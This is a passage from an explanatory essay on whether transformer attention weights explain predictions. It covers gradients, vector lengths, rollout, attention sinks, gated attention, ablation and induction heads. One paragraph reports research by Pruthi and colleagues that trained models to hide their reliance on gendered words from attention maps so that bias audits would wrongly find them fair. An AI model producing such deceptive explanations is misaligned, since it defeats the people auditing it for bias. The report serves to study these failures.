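The same article describes a higher attention weight as meaning that the vector at a word's position was more important for the prediction. Serrano and Smith had tested this claim and found it only roughly true, so it is strange to see it used as a definition. But Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude cautiously that attention explains predictions better or worse depending on the task and dataset. They advise against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and recommend that researchers test their own model.

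Bibal and colleagues also discuss the philosophical argument of Grimsley and colleagues (2020) that attention weights alone can never be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate their effect from the rest of the network. This seems too strong for the simple classifiers in the 2019 experiments. Jain and Wallace changed the weights while holding the hidden states and the final layer fixed, which isolates the effect of the weights about as well as any intervention can. Wiegreffe and Pinter raise a separate and reasonable question about whether the altered network still counts as the same model.

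### Importance scores as the alternative

Bastings and Filippova thought the debate had neglected to ask what the explanations were for and who would use them. They inferred from the papers that the goal was usually to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and that the user was a model developer. A developer wants to find faults in the model, so faithfulness matters more than whether the explanation sounds right. They wrote that it was impossible to argue for attention given this goal and user, because other methods were designed for this job. They found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients instead.

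The methods they recommend need a little care. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, which a gradient measures, from saliency, which is how much the actual input contributed to the output. Suppose a model's output is $3a + b$, with $a = 0$ and $b = 4$. The gradients are 3 and 1, so the model is more sensitive to $a$, but the whole output of 4 came from $b$. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 and 4, which are the correct contributions here.

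This product can fail when the model is very confident. If a single input of 4.6 goes through the function that turns scores into probabilities, the output is about 0.99. The curve is almost flat there, with a gradient of about 0.01, so gradient times input gives only 0.05. Integrated Gradients solves this by moving from a blank baseline $b$ to the real input $x$ in $m$ small steps and averaging the gradients on the way:

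$$\text{IG}_i = \left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right)\right] \cdot (x_i - b_i)$$

With a baseline of 0 and many small steps, the result is about 0.49, which is the full rise in probability from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.99.

Bastings and Filippova point out that a gradient takes one line of code and one extra backward pass through the network, in reply to people who defend attention because it needs little computation. Methods that delete words need more computation because they require one run for the full text and another for each deletion, or 180 runs for an average IMDB review.

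Bastings and Filippova's argument is convincing for the question they chose, but they don't endorse any particular method. The choice can matter a great deal, especially for transformers, where Neely and colleagues found little agreement between methods. A developer who follows their advice may get several conflicting answers, and should check them by deleting the highlighted words and seeing how the prediction changes. Bastings and Filippova also admit that a list of scores, one per word, explains a prediction only in a very narrow sense.

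They allow that attention can still be useful for goals that don't require faithfulness, such as helping people read faster. In one experiment they cite, by Strout and colleagues (2019), people completed a task faster with highlights from attention trained on human examples than with random highlights or those from ordinary attention.

Bibal and colleagues give two reasons for having the debate even though other tools exist. First, the model learns its attention weights anyway, so it would be useful if they could serve as explanations without additional tools. Second, the debate led researchers to develop better kinds of attention. The first reason is mostly about convenience, and running a single backward pass is not much trouble. The second is stronger, because some of the new kinds of attention address causes of the problems that the 2019 experiments exposed.

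### Retraining models to make attention more faithful

Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) noticed that the hidden states of a recurrent network tend to be very similar. This alone can make attention weights meaningless. If three hidden states each contribute 2 to the score, the weighted sum is 2 whatever the weights are. They added a term to the training loss that rewards differences between the hidden states. Afterwards, according to Bastings and Filippova, removing hidden states with large weights changed the model's decision more easily. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) instead trained each hidden state to stay closely connected to its own word, so that a bright square over "waste" would be more closely related to that word.

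Bibal and colleagues describe a more direct approach by Moradi and colleagues (2021) for translation. Moradi's team measured faithfulness with three tests: removing the largest attention weight, making all weights equal, and shuffling them. They then trained the model with a penalty for attention that scored badly. The translations improved as well. This is encouraging, though a model trained to pass these three tests may do better on them than on others.

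The effect of making attention sparse, so that only a few words have any weight, is less certain. Neely and Schouten found that attention correlated much more strongly with importance scores when they counted only the words with nonzero weights. Meister and colleagues (2021), whom Bibal and colleagues cite, found that training for sparsity generally lowered the correlation. A heatmap with three bright words is easier to read, so readers may trust it more than they should.

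Bibal and colleagues see particular promise in supervised attention, which uses people's highlights to train the attention weights. They note that it often improves performance and produces explanations that users accept more readily. But because the weights are trained on people's highlights, people's agreement with the heatmaps is weak evidence of how the model works, as with the captioning model that Liu and colleagues trained on human boxes.

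Pruthi and colleagues (2020) used a similar training method to produce deceptive attention maps. On tasks with gender-biased data, where the models relied heavily on words such as pronouns, they added a penalty for attention to those words. According to Bibal and colleagues, the models kept using the words even though they disappeared from the attention maps. Someone checking the maps for bias would have concluded that the models were fair.

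## What a heatmap of weights leaves out

Pruthi and colleagues trained their models to produce misleading attention maps, but an ordinary transformer's map can also mislead people, even though it shows every weight correctly. A head's output depends on the vectors it adds up as well as on their weights, and above the first layer those vectors already contain information from other tokens. Many heads also put most of their weight on a token that contributes almost nothing to the output.

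### The length of the value vectors

After a head has summed its weighted values, the model multiplies the sum by an output matrix. Multiplying each value by the output matrix first would give the same result, so we can think of each token as having one transformed vector, $f(x_j)$, and of the head's output as a weighted sum of these:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

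A heatmap shows only the weights $\alpha_{ij}$. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5. The first adds a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the output, and the second adds one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The second token contributes more than five times as much, even though the heatmap shows it with one ninth of the weight.

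Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, instead of the weight alone. They computed both measures for all 144 heads of BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In an average head, the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths before weighting was 22% of their mean. This variation is modest, since weights in the same row can easily differ by a factor of a hundred. In the most uneven head, however, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

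The larger problem is that the vectors' lengths often cancel the weights. BERT's input has a classification token at the start and a separator token after each passage. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and only −0.06 for everything else. The brightest squares in a BERT heatmap are therefore often the least reliable. Ordinary words show no such systematic cancellation, although two with the same weight can still contribute quite different amounts.

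BERT also seems to discount common words by giving them shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. A heatmap can therefore show "the" and an unusual noun as equally bright even when the noun contributes much more.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the lengths on German-to-English translation, where reference alignments exist. For each English word, they picked the German word with either the largest weight or the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8 using weights and 25.0 using lengths, compared with 28.4 for the standard program fast-align. A transformer's attention therefore contains better alignments than its weights show.

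The choice of layer mattered even more. Averaged over all layers, the error rate was 68.5 with weights and 60.4 with lengths. It also mattered which English word they matched to the attention. When the decoder had just received "a" and was about to produce "student", its early layers attended to "ein" and its later layers to "Schüler". Someone who matches an early layer's attention to the word about to be produced will therefore see a grid shifted by one word. The German–English grid that puzzled Koehn and Knowles had a similar shift, though it came from a recurrent network and may have had a different cause.

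A heatmap of vector lengths also leaves out information. Two contributions of equal length can point in opposite directions and cancel, as 0.5 and −0.5 do, and later layers may make little use of a long vector. A map of lengths is still an improvement on a map of weights, because each length depends on both the attention weight and the vector it multiplies.

### Different weights with the same output

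A head can sometimes produce exactly the same output with different weights, like Jain and Wallace's recurrent classifiers. Suppose the values of three tokens are the single numbers 2, 1 and 0. Weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give an output of 1.2, and so do weights of 0.55, 0.1 and 0.35. A value vector in BERT has 64 numbers instead of one, which limits how the weights can change without changing the output, but a long text has enough tokens that different weights can still give the same result.

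Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved this in general. With $n$ tokens and value vectors of $d$ numbers, the weights for each token can vary in at least

$$n - d - 1$$

independent directions without changing the head's output, provided that $n$ is larger than $d + 1$. The 1 comes from the requirement that the weights add up to 1. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so there is always room for at least a small change in each direction. For a text of 128 tokens in BERT, there are at least 63 directions. Everything after the head receives the same input, so the model's prediction stays the same too.

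*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this proof ignores how the model generates the weights. Perhaps no query and keys would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter had raised much the same objection against Jain and Wallace, and it is a good reason not to conclude that a trained head could just as easily have produced a different map.

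The proof also has little relevance to most teaching pictures, because their sentences are short. The sentence about the tired animal has roughly a dozen tokens, far fewer than 64. In texts this short, changing the weights would generally change the output.

For longer texts, Brunner and colleagues suggest "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In the example with the values 2, 1 and 0, the weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 become 0.48, 0.24 and 0. The output is still 1.2, but the third token now has no weight because its value is zero. The new weights no longer add up to 1, and in other cases some are negative, so people cannot read them as proportions. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* proposes a different correction that keeps the weights non-negative and adding up to 1.

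In BERT, effective attention became less similar to ordinary attention as texts grew longer, and the large peak at the separator token in the middle layers disappeared. For texts of fewer than 64 tokens, effective and ordinary attention were identical. Effective attention therefore can't replace measuring vector lengths, because in a short text it leaves a weight of 0.9 on a very short vector unchanged.

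### What the vectors in later layers contain

In the first layer of a transformer, attention lines connect individual tokens, because each token's vector does not yet contain information from the others. Each later layer works with vectors that earlier layers have mixed. Vaswani and colleagues took their pictures from the fifth of six layers, after four rounds of mixing.

Brunner and colleagues estimated how much mixing occurs in BERT using gradients. They calculated how strongly the vector $e_j$ at position $j$ responds to a small change in each input token $x_i$, and expressed this as a share of the total:

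$$c_{ij} = \frac{\|\partial e_j / \partial x_i\|}{\sum_k \|\partial e_j / \partial x_k\|}$$

After the first layer, a position's own token had a median share of 30.6%. This fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the twelfth. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an even split would have given each token about 1.7%. A position's own token therefore still mattered more than most others, but in the last two layers another token had the largest share at 30% of positions. Much of the influence from other tokens came from nearby words.

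Yet the original tokens were usually easy to recover. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear function to turn the final-layer vectors back into input vectors, then looked for the closest match in the same text. They found the right token 93% of the time. The function only had to distinguish a word from the few dozen others in its text, which makes the result somewhat less impressive.

The two results are compatible, since a vector can hold enough information to identify its word and still be affected mostly by changes to other words. The gradient measures sensitivity, so the 10.7% is not the share of the vector that comes from the word.

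### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, the method that Neely and colleagues used on DistilBERT, tries to correct for mixing by following the weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, describe it in three steps:

1. Average the weights of all heads in each layer, which gives one grid $W$ per layer.
2. Average each grid with the identity matrix $I$, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The result, $A = 0.5W + 0.5I$, is a rough way to include the residual connection.
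3. Multiply the grids from the last layer down to the first, $A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$.

Suppose a model that generates text has two identical layers and an input of two tokens. Token 1 can attend only to itself, and token 2 gives a weight of 0.5 to each token. The first two steps give

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

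and multiplying the two layers gives

$$A \times A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.4375 & 0.5625 \end{pmatrix}$$

Token 1 therefore has a share of about 0.44 in the final vector at position 2. Its information can reach that position by two routes. It can stay at position 1 during the first layer and move in the second, which contributes 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. Or it can move in the first layer and stay at position 2 during the second, which contributes 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19. Rollout adds up all such routes, whereas a heatmap of the second layer shows only the weight of 0.5.

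Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model has to rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". They measured each token's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" token and recording how much the probability of the right answer changed. At the final layer, these scores had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout.

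They also tested attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input token to the final vector. It did about as well, with a correlation of 0.70. Both methods did much worse on DistilBERT, a real pretrained model, tested on 100 sentences from film reviews. This time the comparison was with gradients, and raw attention had a correlation of 0.09, rollout 0.13 and attention flow 0.14. An improvement of 0.04 on so few sentences gives little reason to trust rollout.

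Rollout still ignores several things:

- It treats all value vectors as equally long and all heads as equally important.
- It leaves out the feed-forward networks.
- It always gives the residual connection a share of one half, even if the vector on that path is ten times as long as what attention adds to it.
- It has no negative numbers, so it cannot show that a word counted against the model's answer.

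Rollout also produces the same map whichever answer it is used to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. If a classifier gives similar scores to "scratch" and "dent", the map cannot show which parts of the image favor each.

Rollout is particularly problematic for models that generate text because it favors early tokens. In the two-token example, token 2 attends equally to both tokens in every layer, but token 1's share keeps growing as identical layers are added and reaches about 97% after twelve, because information flows from token 1 to token 2 but never back. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias and recommend adjusting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

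*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for what rollout calculates, not for the exact changes in a transformer's hidden states. Anyone publishing a rollout map should make this distinction in the caption.

### BERT's separator token

Rollout also counts a large weight on BERT's separator token as a large flow of information, and such weights are very common. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) collected attention maps for 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The separator occurs twice in each passage, so it would receive about 1/64 of the attention if the attention were spread evenly, but it received over half in layers 6 to 10.

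Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to the separator is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, because the separator's own position put more than 90% of its attention on itself and the other separator. If BERT used the separator to collect a summary of the passage, that position should attend broadly to the words. Softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when there is nothing useful to collect, so the head puts them where they do no harm. In one head, for instance, direct objects attend to their verbs, while most words that aren't nouns attend to the separator.

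They tested the idea by calculating how much BERT's prediction error would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onward, where the separator starts to receive a lot of attention, changing its weight had very little effect. This test only measures the effect of small changes, so it would not be enough alone. But the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found at the separator also support the idea, as does the separator's disappearance from effective attention. I find the no-op explanation convincing for BERT because these are three different kinds of measurement.

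Clark and colleagues also found four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token on average, and five that did so for the next token. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention broadly, usually putting at most 10% on any single word. Most heads put little attention on the current token, contrary to what *The Illustrated Transformer* suggests.

To find heads that track grammatical relations, they took the word with the largest weight as the head's prediction and checked it against sentences with those relations marked. They compared each head with the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for some of the relations.

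| Relation | Best attention head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| From a determiner such as "the" to its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| From a direct object to its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| From a preposition to its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| From a subject to its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| From a noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

These results are informative because they can be compared with fixed-distance rules. Always picking the next word does as well as the 70.4% for nouns that modify nouns, so that score alone doesn't show grammatical knowledge. The result for direct objects is much stronger because no fixed-distance rule is nearly as accurate, though no single head is good at grammar in general.

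Another head linked words to earlier mentions of the same person or thing. It was right 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest earlier mention with the same main word was right 52% of the time, and a simple rule-based system 69%. For pronouns, the head scored 64% and the rule-based system 70%. A line from "it" to "animal" can therefore reflect a real tendency of a head, but that tendency fails in about a third of cases.

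Clark and colleagues then trained a small classifier to combine the weights of all heads. Given the weights and a standard vector for each word, it was right 77% of the time about which word another depends on. A network that used the word vectors and distances but no attention was right 58% of the time. Attention maps therefore contain a good deal of grammatical information, spread over many heads. This doesn't show that BERT uses the information for a particular prediction, and Clark and colleagues say they wanted to know what BERT had learned, not to explain its predictions.

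Even their paper omits the separator in places. In the grammar tests, they ignored both special tokens when picking the word with the largest weight, though including them would have made little difference for most heads. In the picture of the head for prepositions, they left out the separator's lines "for clarity". This makes the picture clearer, but readers cannot see how often the head was idle.

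### The first token in models that generate text

In models that generate text, the token that receives all this attention is usually the first one. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run models on very long texts while keeping only the most recent tokens in memory, but found that models worked poorly unless they also kept the first several tokens. They then trained a small model with a special sink token at the start of every text. Attention concentrated on that token across layers and heads, and it was the only early token the model needed to keep.

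A sink can act as a switch for an attention head. Suppose the sink has an attention score of 3 and three other tokens have scores of 0. Softmax gives the sink a weight of 0.87 and the others about 0.04 each. If one of the others now matches the pattern the head responds to and its score rises to 6, its weight becomes 0.95 and the sink's drops to 0.05. When the sink's value vector is short, the head contributes very little until a token matches that pattern.

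*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows a real head that works this way in Gemma 7B, a language model from Google. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token at the beginning of the text. The beginning token has the shortest value vector, and the apostrophe has the longest. In a heatmap, the rows where the head is idle are as bright as the rows where it is active.

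The first position is a natural place for a sink because every later token can attend to it and it never receives information from them. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's key and value vectors are both much shorter than those of other tokens. The token still receives high attention scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* that the first attention layer separates the first token from the rest, and a few neurons then make its hidden state vector very long. When a text repeats one word many times, the repeated tokens receive about as much attention as a normal first token, which is good evidence that the model isn't responding to the word's meaning.

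Barbero and colleagues go further and argue that sinks are useful because deep models would otherwise mix their tokens too much. If every head in every layer blended information, the vectors would become more and more alike, so larger models and models for longer texts should need more idle heads. Their measurements fit this prediction. They counted the heads in Llama 3.1, Meta's family of language models, that on average gave the first token a weight of at least 0.8. The share was 46% in the smallest model, 73% in the middle one and 78% in the largest, which has 16,128 heads. (Their introduction describes the last figure as a share of attention, but the measurement counts heads. It implies that the first token received at least about 63% of all attention.)

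They also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Models trained on 128 tokens at a time had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. The no-op explanation alone does not obviously predict this, because a head can also have nothing to do in a short text.

Another of their experiments is less convincing. They replaced "greatest" with "best" in the input to Gemma 7B, and the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the beginning token. But some of the extra spread could come from damage to the model rather than from the missing sink. When they trained small models that always had a beginning token in first position, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

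### Gates that reduce sinks

If heads use sinks to do nothing, giving them another way to do nothing should make the sinks disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tried this by adding a gate to each head. After the head has computed its weighted sum $Y$, the model multiplies every number in it by a factor between 0 and 1:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

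Here $X$ contains the vectors of the tokens that are collecting information, $W_\theta$ contains learned parameters, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies matching numbers. A factor near 0 brings the matching output number close to 0, whatever the attention weights are.

In a 15-billion-parameter model, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The researchers also tried gates with various restrictions.

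| Gate | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| A factor for each number in a head's output | 4.8% |
| One factor for each head's whole output | 7.3% |
| The same factors for all heads | 30.1% |
| Factors applied to the values before the weighted sum | 29.7% |
| Factors that do not depend on the input | 36.4% |
| Factors limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% |

This pattern strongly supports the no-op explanation. The sink almost disappears only when the gate can switch off a particular head for a particular token. When the gate can't go below 0.5, it can't switch any head off completely, and the sink stays.

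Attention sinks often occur together with very large numbers in the first token's hidden states, but Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks don't require them. The gate on the values reduced the largest numbers in the hidden states from about 1,053 to 125, yet the first token still received 29.7% of the attention.

The main gate slightly improved the model's predictions. A smaller gated model did much better on very long texts than the version without gates, scoring 58.8 compared with 31.7 on a test with 128,000 tokens.

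Attention maps of gated models should look tidier, but they don't show the factor by which the gate multiplies a head's output. That factor averaged only 0.116, so a head can have sharp lines between interesting words while the gate removes most of its output. In an ordinary transformer, a bright sink is at least a hint that the head is idle.

### Opening a live GPT-2 map

A learner who types a sentence into a tool that runs GPT-2 sees a triangular grid, because tokens can't attend to later ones. The top row has a single square with a weight of 1. Below it, many heads show a bright first column and little else. In a tool that draws lines instead, the lines converge on the first word. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) measured this for GPT-2 Medium on web text. The first token received 52% of all attention and had the largest weight in 76% of the rows.

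The bright column is confusing for someone who has just seen the line from "it" to "animal". GPT-2 does not need a special beginning token to form an attention sink, so the column may belong to the first word the learner typed, such as "The" in "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired". Learners may conclude that "The" is very important to GPT-2, or that the tool is broken. A good exercise is to put "Yesterday" in front of the sentence. Most of the attention on "The" should move to "Yesterday", which would show that it depends more on position than on the word.

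Tools can avoid the confusion by hiding the first column, as AttentionViz lets users do. If the tool leaves the other weights as they are, many rows become almost black, which correctly suggests that the head is doing little there. If it rescales them, as AttentionViz does, idle rows start to look active. Take two rows from the same head:

| | First token | "animal" | "street" | "animal" after rescaling | "street" after rescaling |
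|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active row | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Idle row | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The rows are visibly different before rescaling but look nearly the same afterwards, and a learner could easily invent a reason why the head gives more weight to "animal" in the idle row. A plotting program that sets its brightest color to the largest remaining weight can have a similar effect on a whole head.

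Multiplying each weight by the length of its transformed vector would be better than hiding any weights. If the first token's vector has a length of 0.1 and the others have a length of 2, the active row becomes 0.01, 1.2 and 0.6, and the idle row becomes 0.095, 0.06 and 0.04. On a common color scale, the first column fades, the active row stays bright and the idle row is dark. A tool could show this view next to the ordinary weights, so that learners see both the sink and how little it adds.

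## Experiments that remove or alter attention heads in transformers

Even a map of vector lengths doesn't show whether the rest of the model uses a head's output, or whether another head supplies the same information. Researchers can therefore test what a heatmap suggests about a head by removing or altering the head and seeing how the model's answer changes.

### Changing one head

The head with the line from "it" to "The animal" may identify what "it" refers to. We can test this with a model that translates into French, because the correct translation of "it" is "il" if it means the animal and "elle" if it means the street ("la rue").

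The simplest test is ablation. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, write a layer's attention output as a sum over its heads and give each head a switch $\xi_h$:

$$\text{output} = \sum_h \xi_h \,\text{head}_h$$

Each head's switch is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the head. If the probability of "il" then falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the model depended on the head for this choice. If it falls only to 0.88, the head may do little here, or other heads may do the same job.

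Activation patching is more specific, because it uses a second sentence that differs only in what "it" refers to:

1. Run the model on "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired" and save the head's output at "it".
2. Run it on the same sentence with "wide" instead of "tired", and record the probability of "il", say 0.1.
3. Run the second sentence again, but replace the head's output at "it" with the saved one.

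If the probability of "il" rises to 0.6, the head's output carries information that the model uses to choose the pronoun. (All these probabilities are invented.)

Setting an attention head's output to zero can disrupt later layers even when the values removed carry no information about the text. Suppose one number in the output is always close to 5. Later layers adapted to that value during training, so changing it to 0 disrupts them. Mean ablation avoids this problem by replacing the head's output with its average instead of zero.

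An ablation can also remove something other than the intended head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined a program that zeroed numbers after GPT-2's output matrix had mixed the heads, so it deleted a slice of the mixture instead of one head. On a copying task, the effects it measured correlated at only 0.06 with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

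The measured effect of removing a head also depends on the metric. GPT-2 got 99.5% of Huang's copying task right. If removing a head lowers the probability of the right word from 0.9 to 0.6, that word is still the top prediction, so accuracy doesn't change, but the natural logarithm of the probability falls from −0.11 to −0.51.

### How many heads a model needs

In 2019, two teams tested how many attention heads a trained transformer needs. Michel and colleagues used a large English-to-French model with 16 heads per layer and removed its encoder's 96 heads one at a time. Only 8 removals changed the BLEU score by a statistically significant amount, and half of those raised it. The full model scored 36.05, and the worst single removal lowered the score by 0.53.

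They then reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. This barely affected performance for most layers, but the translation model lost 13.56 BLEU when the reduced layer was the last layer of attention from the decoder to the source sentence, the kind of attention shown in the 2014 grids. When they removed heads across the whole network, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% from the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance fell noticeably. Removing more made it drop sharply.

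A head can contribute to a model's output even if removing it alone doesn't change that output, so these experiments don't show that most heads do nothing. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the score of the right word, which needs a score above 2 to be chosen. The model still chooses the word if either head is removed, but not if both are. Michel and colleagues rightly call heads redundant "given the rest of the model".

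Some heads may nevertheless be unnecessary. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a simplified mathematical model in which about one head per hidden feature of the data is enough, so a network with eight heads could do without about five of them if the data had three features. The extra heads still produce attention maps, as do the idle heads that attend to a sink.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) tested which attention heads would remain after pruning. They gave each of the 48 encoder heads in a translation model a gate that could shut it off, then continued training with a penalty for open gates. An English-to-Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU with 10 heads left, and a model trained on film subtitles lost 0.25 BLEU with 4 left.

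The researchers had already identified three kinds of head from the attention maps. Positional heads put their largest weight on the same neighbor, either the previous or the next token, at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads picked out a grammatical relation, such as a verb's object, clearly more often than a fixed-distance rule would. In every model, one head in the first layer tended to point to the rarest words in the sentence. The positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed, and a model with only 17 heads left still had all three kinds.

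Because training continued while the gates closed, the experiment doesn't show exactly what each head did in the original model. As heads were removed, the remaining ones took over some of their functions, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations. But the result is good evidence that the patterns people had recognized in the attention maps were useful for translation.

Voita and colleagues also compared the sharpness of each head's map with the head's importance. They measured sharpness as the head's largest attention weight, excluding the end-of-sentence token, averaged over many tokens. They estimated importance by tracing the predicted word's score back through the network and calculating each head's share. The two measures agreed reasonably well, so heads with sharp maps were mostly important. The clear exception was the rare-word head, which was the most important in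 its layer but had a blurry map, so someone browsing the maps for sharp lines would probably have skipped it.

Kadem and Zheng (2026) misreport this result in their review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. They write that the positional heads were among the least important, but Voita and colleagues found that these heads were largely among the most important.

### Induction heads

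The induction head is the best-known case where a guess from an attention map held up. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it using random tokens that repeat, so that grammar and meaning can't help. After "A B … A", the head attends from the second A to B and makes the model more likely to produce B next. This usually takes two heads in different layers:

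1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The vector at B now contains the information that A came before.
2. At the second A, the induction head's query matches keys with that information, so B gets a large weight.
3. The induction head's value and output matrices turn the vector at B into a higher score for B as the next token.

The induction head's attention map shows only the result of the second step. The head attends to B because B's position carries information about A, and B's own identity hardly affects the attention weight.

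Researchers measure this pattern with an induction score. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) computes it on a sequence of $N$ tokens repeated twice, by averaging the weights from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence:

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the weight from position $i$ to position $j$. For "A B C A B C", $N$ is 3 and only two weights count, from the second A to the first B and from the second B to the first C. If they are 0.9 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

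A high score doesn't show how a head uses the token it attends to. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that had the right attention pattern but made the attended token less likely instead of more likely. These heads would look just like induction heads on a heatmap, because the difference is in their value and output matrices.

Researchers need ablation to show whether a model relies on an attention head. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a version that sets a head's output to zero but leaves its queries, keys and attention weights unchanged. Removing a single head this way leaves its heatmap the same, although the head no longer contributes anything.

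Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from the text it has just read, by how much better the model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. In small models without feed-forward networks, almost all of this improvement seemed to come from induction heads, since removing them eliminated it. Removing induction heads also reduced the improvement in small models with feed-forward networks, but Olsson and colleagues consider this only suggestive evidence that these heads are the main cause.

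"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The evidence for those models was mostly that in-context learning improved suddenly during training, just as induction heads formed. The paper also describes small transformers altered so that each key could include some of the previous token's key. One-layer transformers normally can't form induction heads, but with this change they could, and they then showed the same sudden improvement. This is good evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning in very small models, but a large model may have other ways to learn from its context.

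In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used ablations to compare induction heads with "function vector" heads, which carry information about what the task is. They tested 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters on tasks that the prompt explained through ten examples. For instance, a prompt might contain ten pairs of opposites followed by one more word.

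Researchers found the function vector heads by patching. They averaged a head's output over ordinary prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the prompts' examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "small", and replaced the head's output on these shuffled prompts with the earlier average. If the right answer became more likely, the head had supplied information about the task that the shuffled examples no longer provided.

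Removing induction heads made the models worse at these tasks, but some of those heads also carried task information. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads did little more damage than removing random heads when Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function vector heads intact. But induction heads mattered more than function vector heads on Olsson and colleagues' measure in all but the smaller models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern. Induction heads therefore seem to matter more for predicting later tokens in a long text than for learning a task from examples.

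Feed-forward networks also affect copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed the strongest induction head from small open models and, separately, the feed-forward network in the same layer. In a model with 70 million parameters, removing the head lowered the copying score by 1.41, and removing the feed-forward network lowered it by 2.16.

Ablation without attention maps can also mislead people. Huang's correct ablation tested GPT-2 on completing "A B C D. A B C" with D. It identified five heads whose removal lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads. These heads could be mistaken for induction heads, but three of them are in the first layer, where no earlier head can have added the previous token's information to the keys, as induction heads require. A larger repeat of the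 test also gave no clear evidence that the five heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic, so they may do something more general that many tasks need.

### Why a head attends where it does

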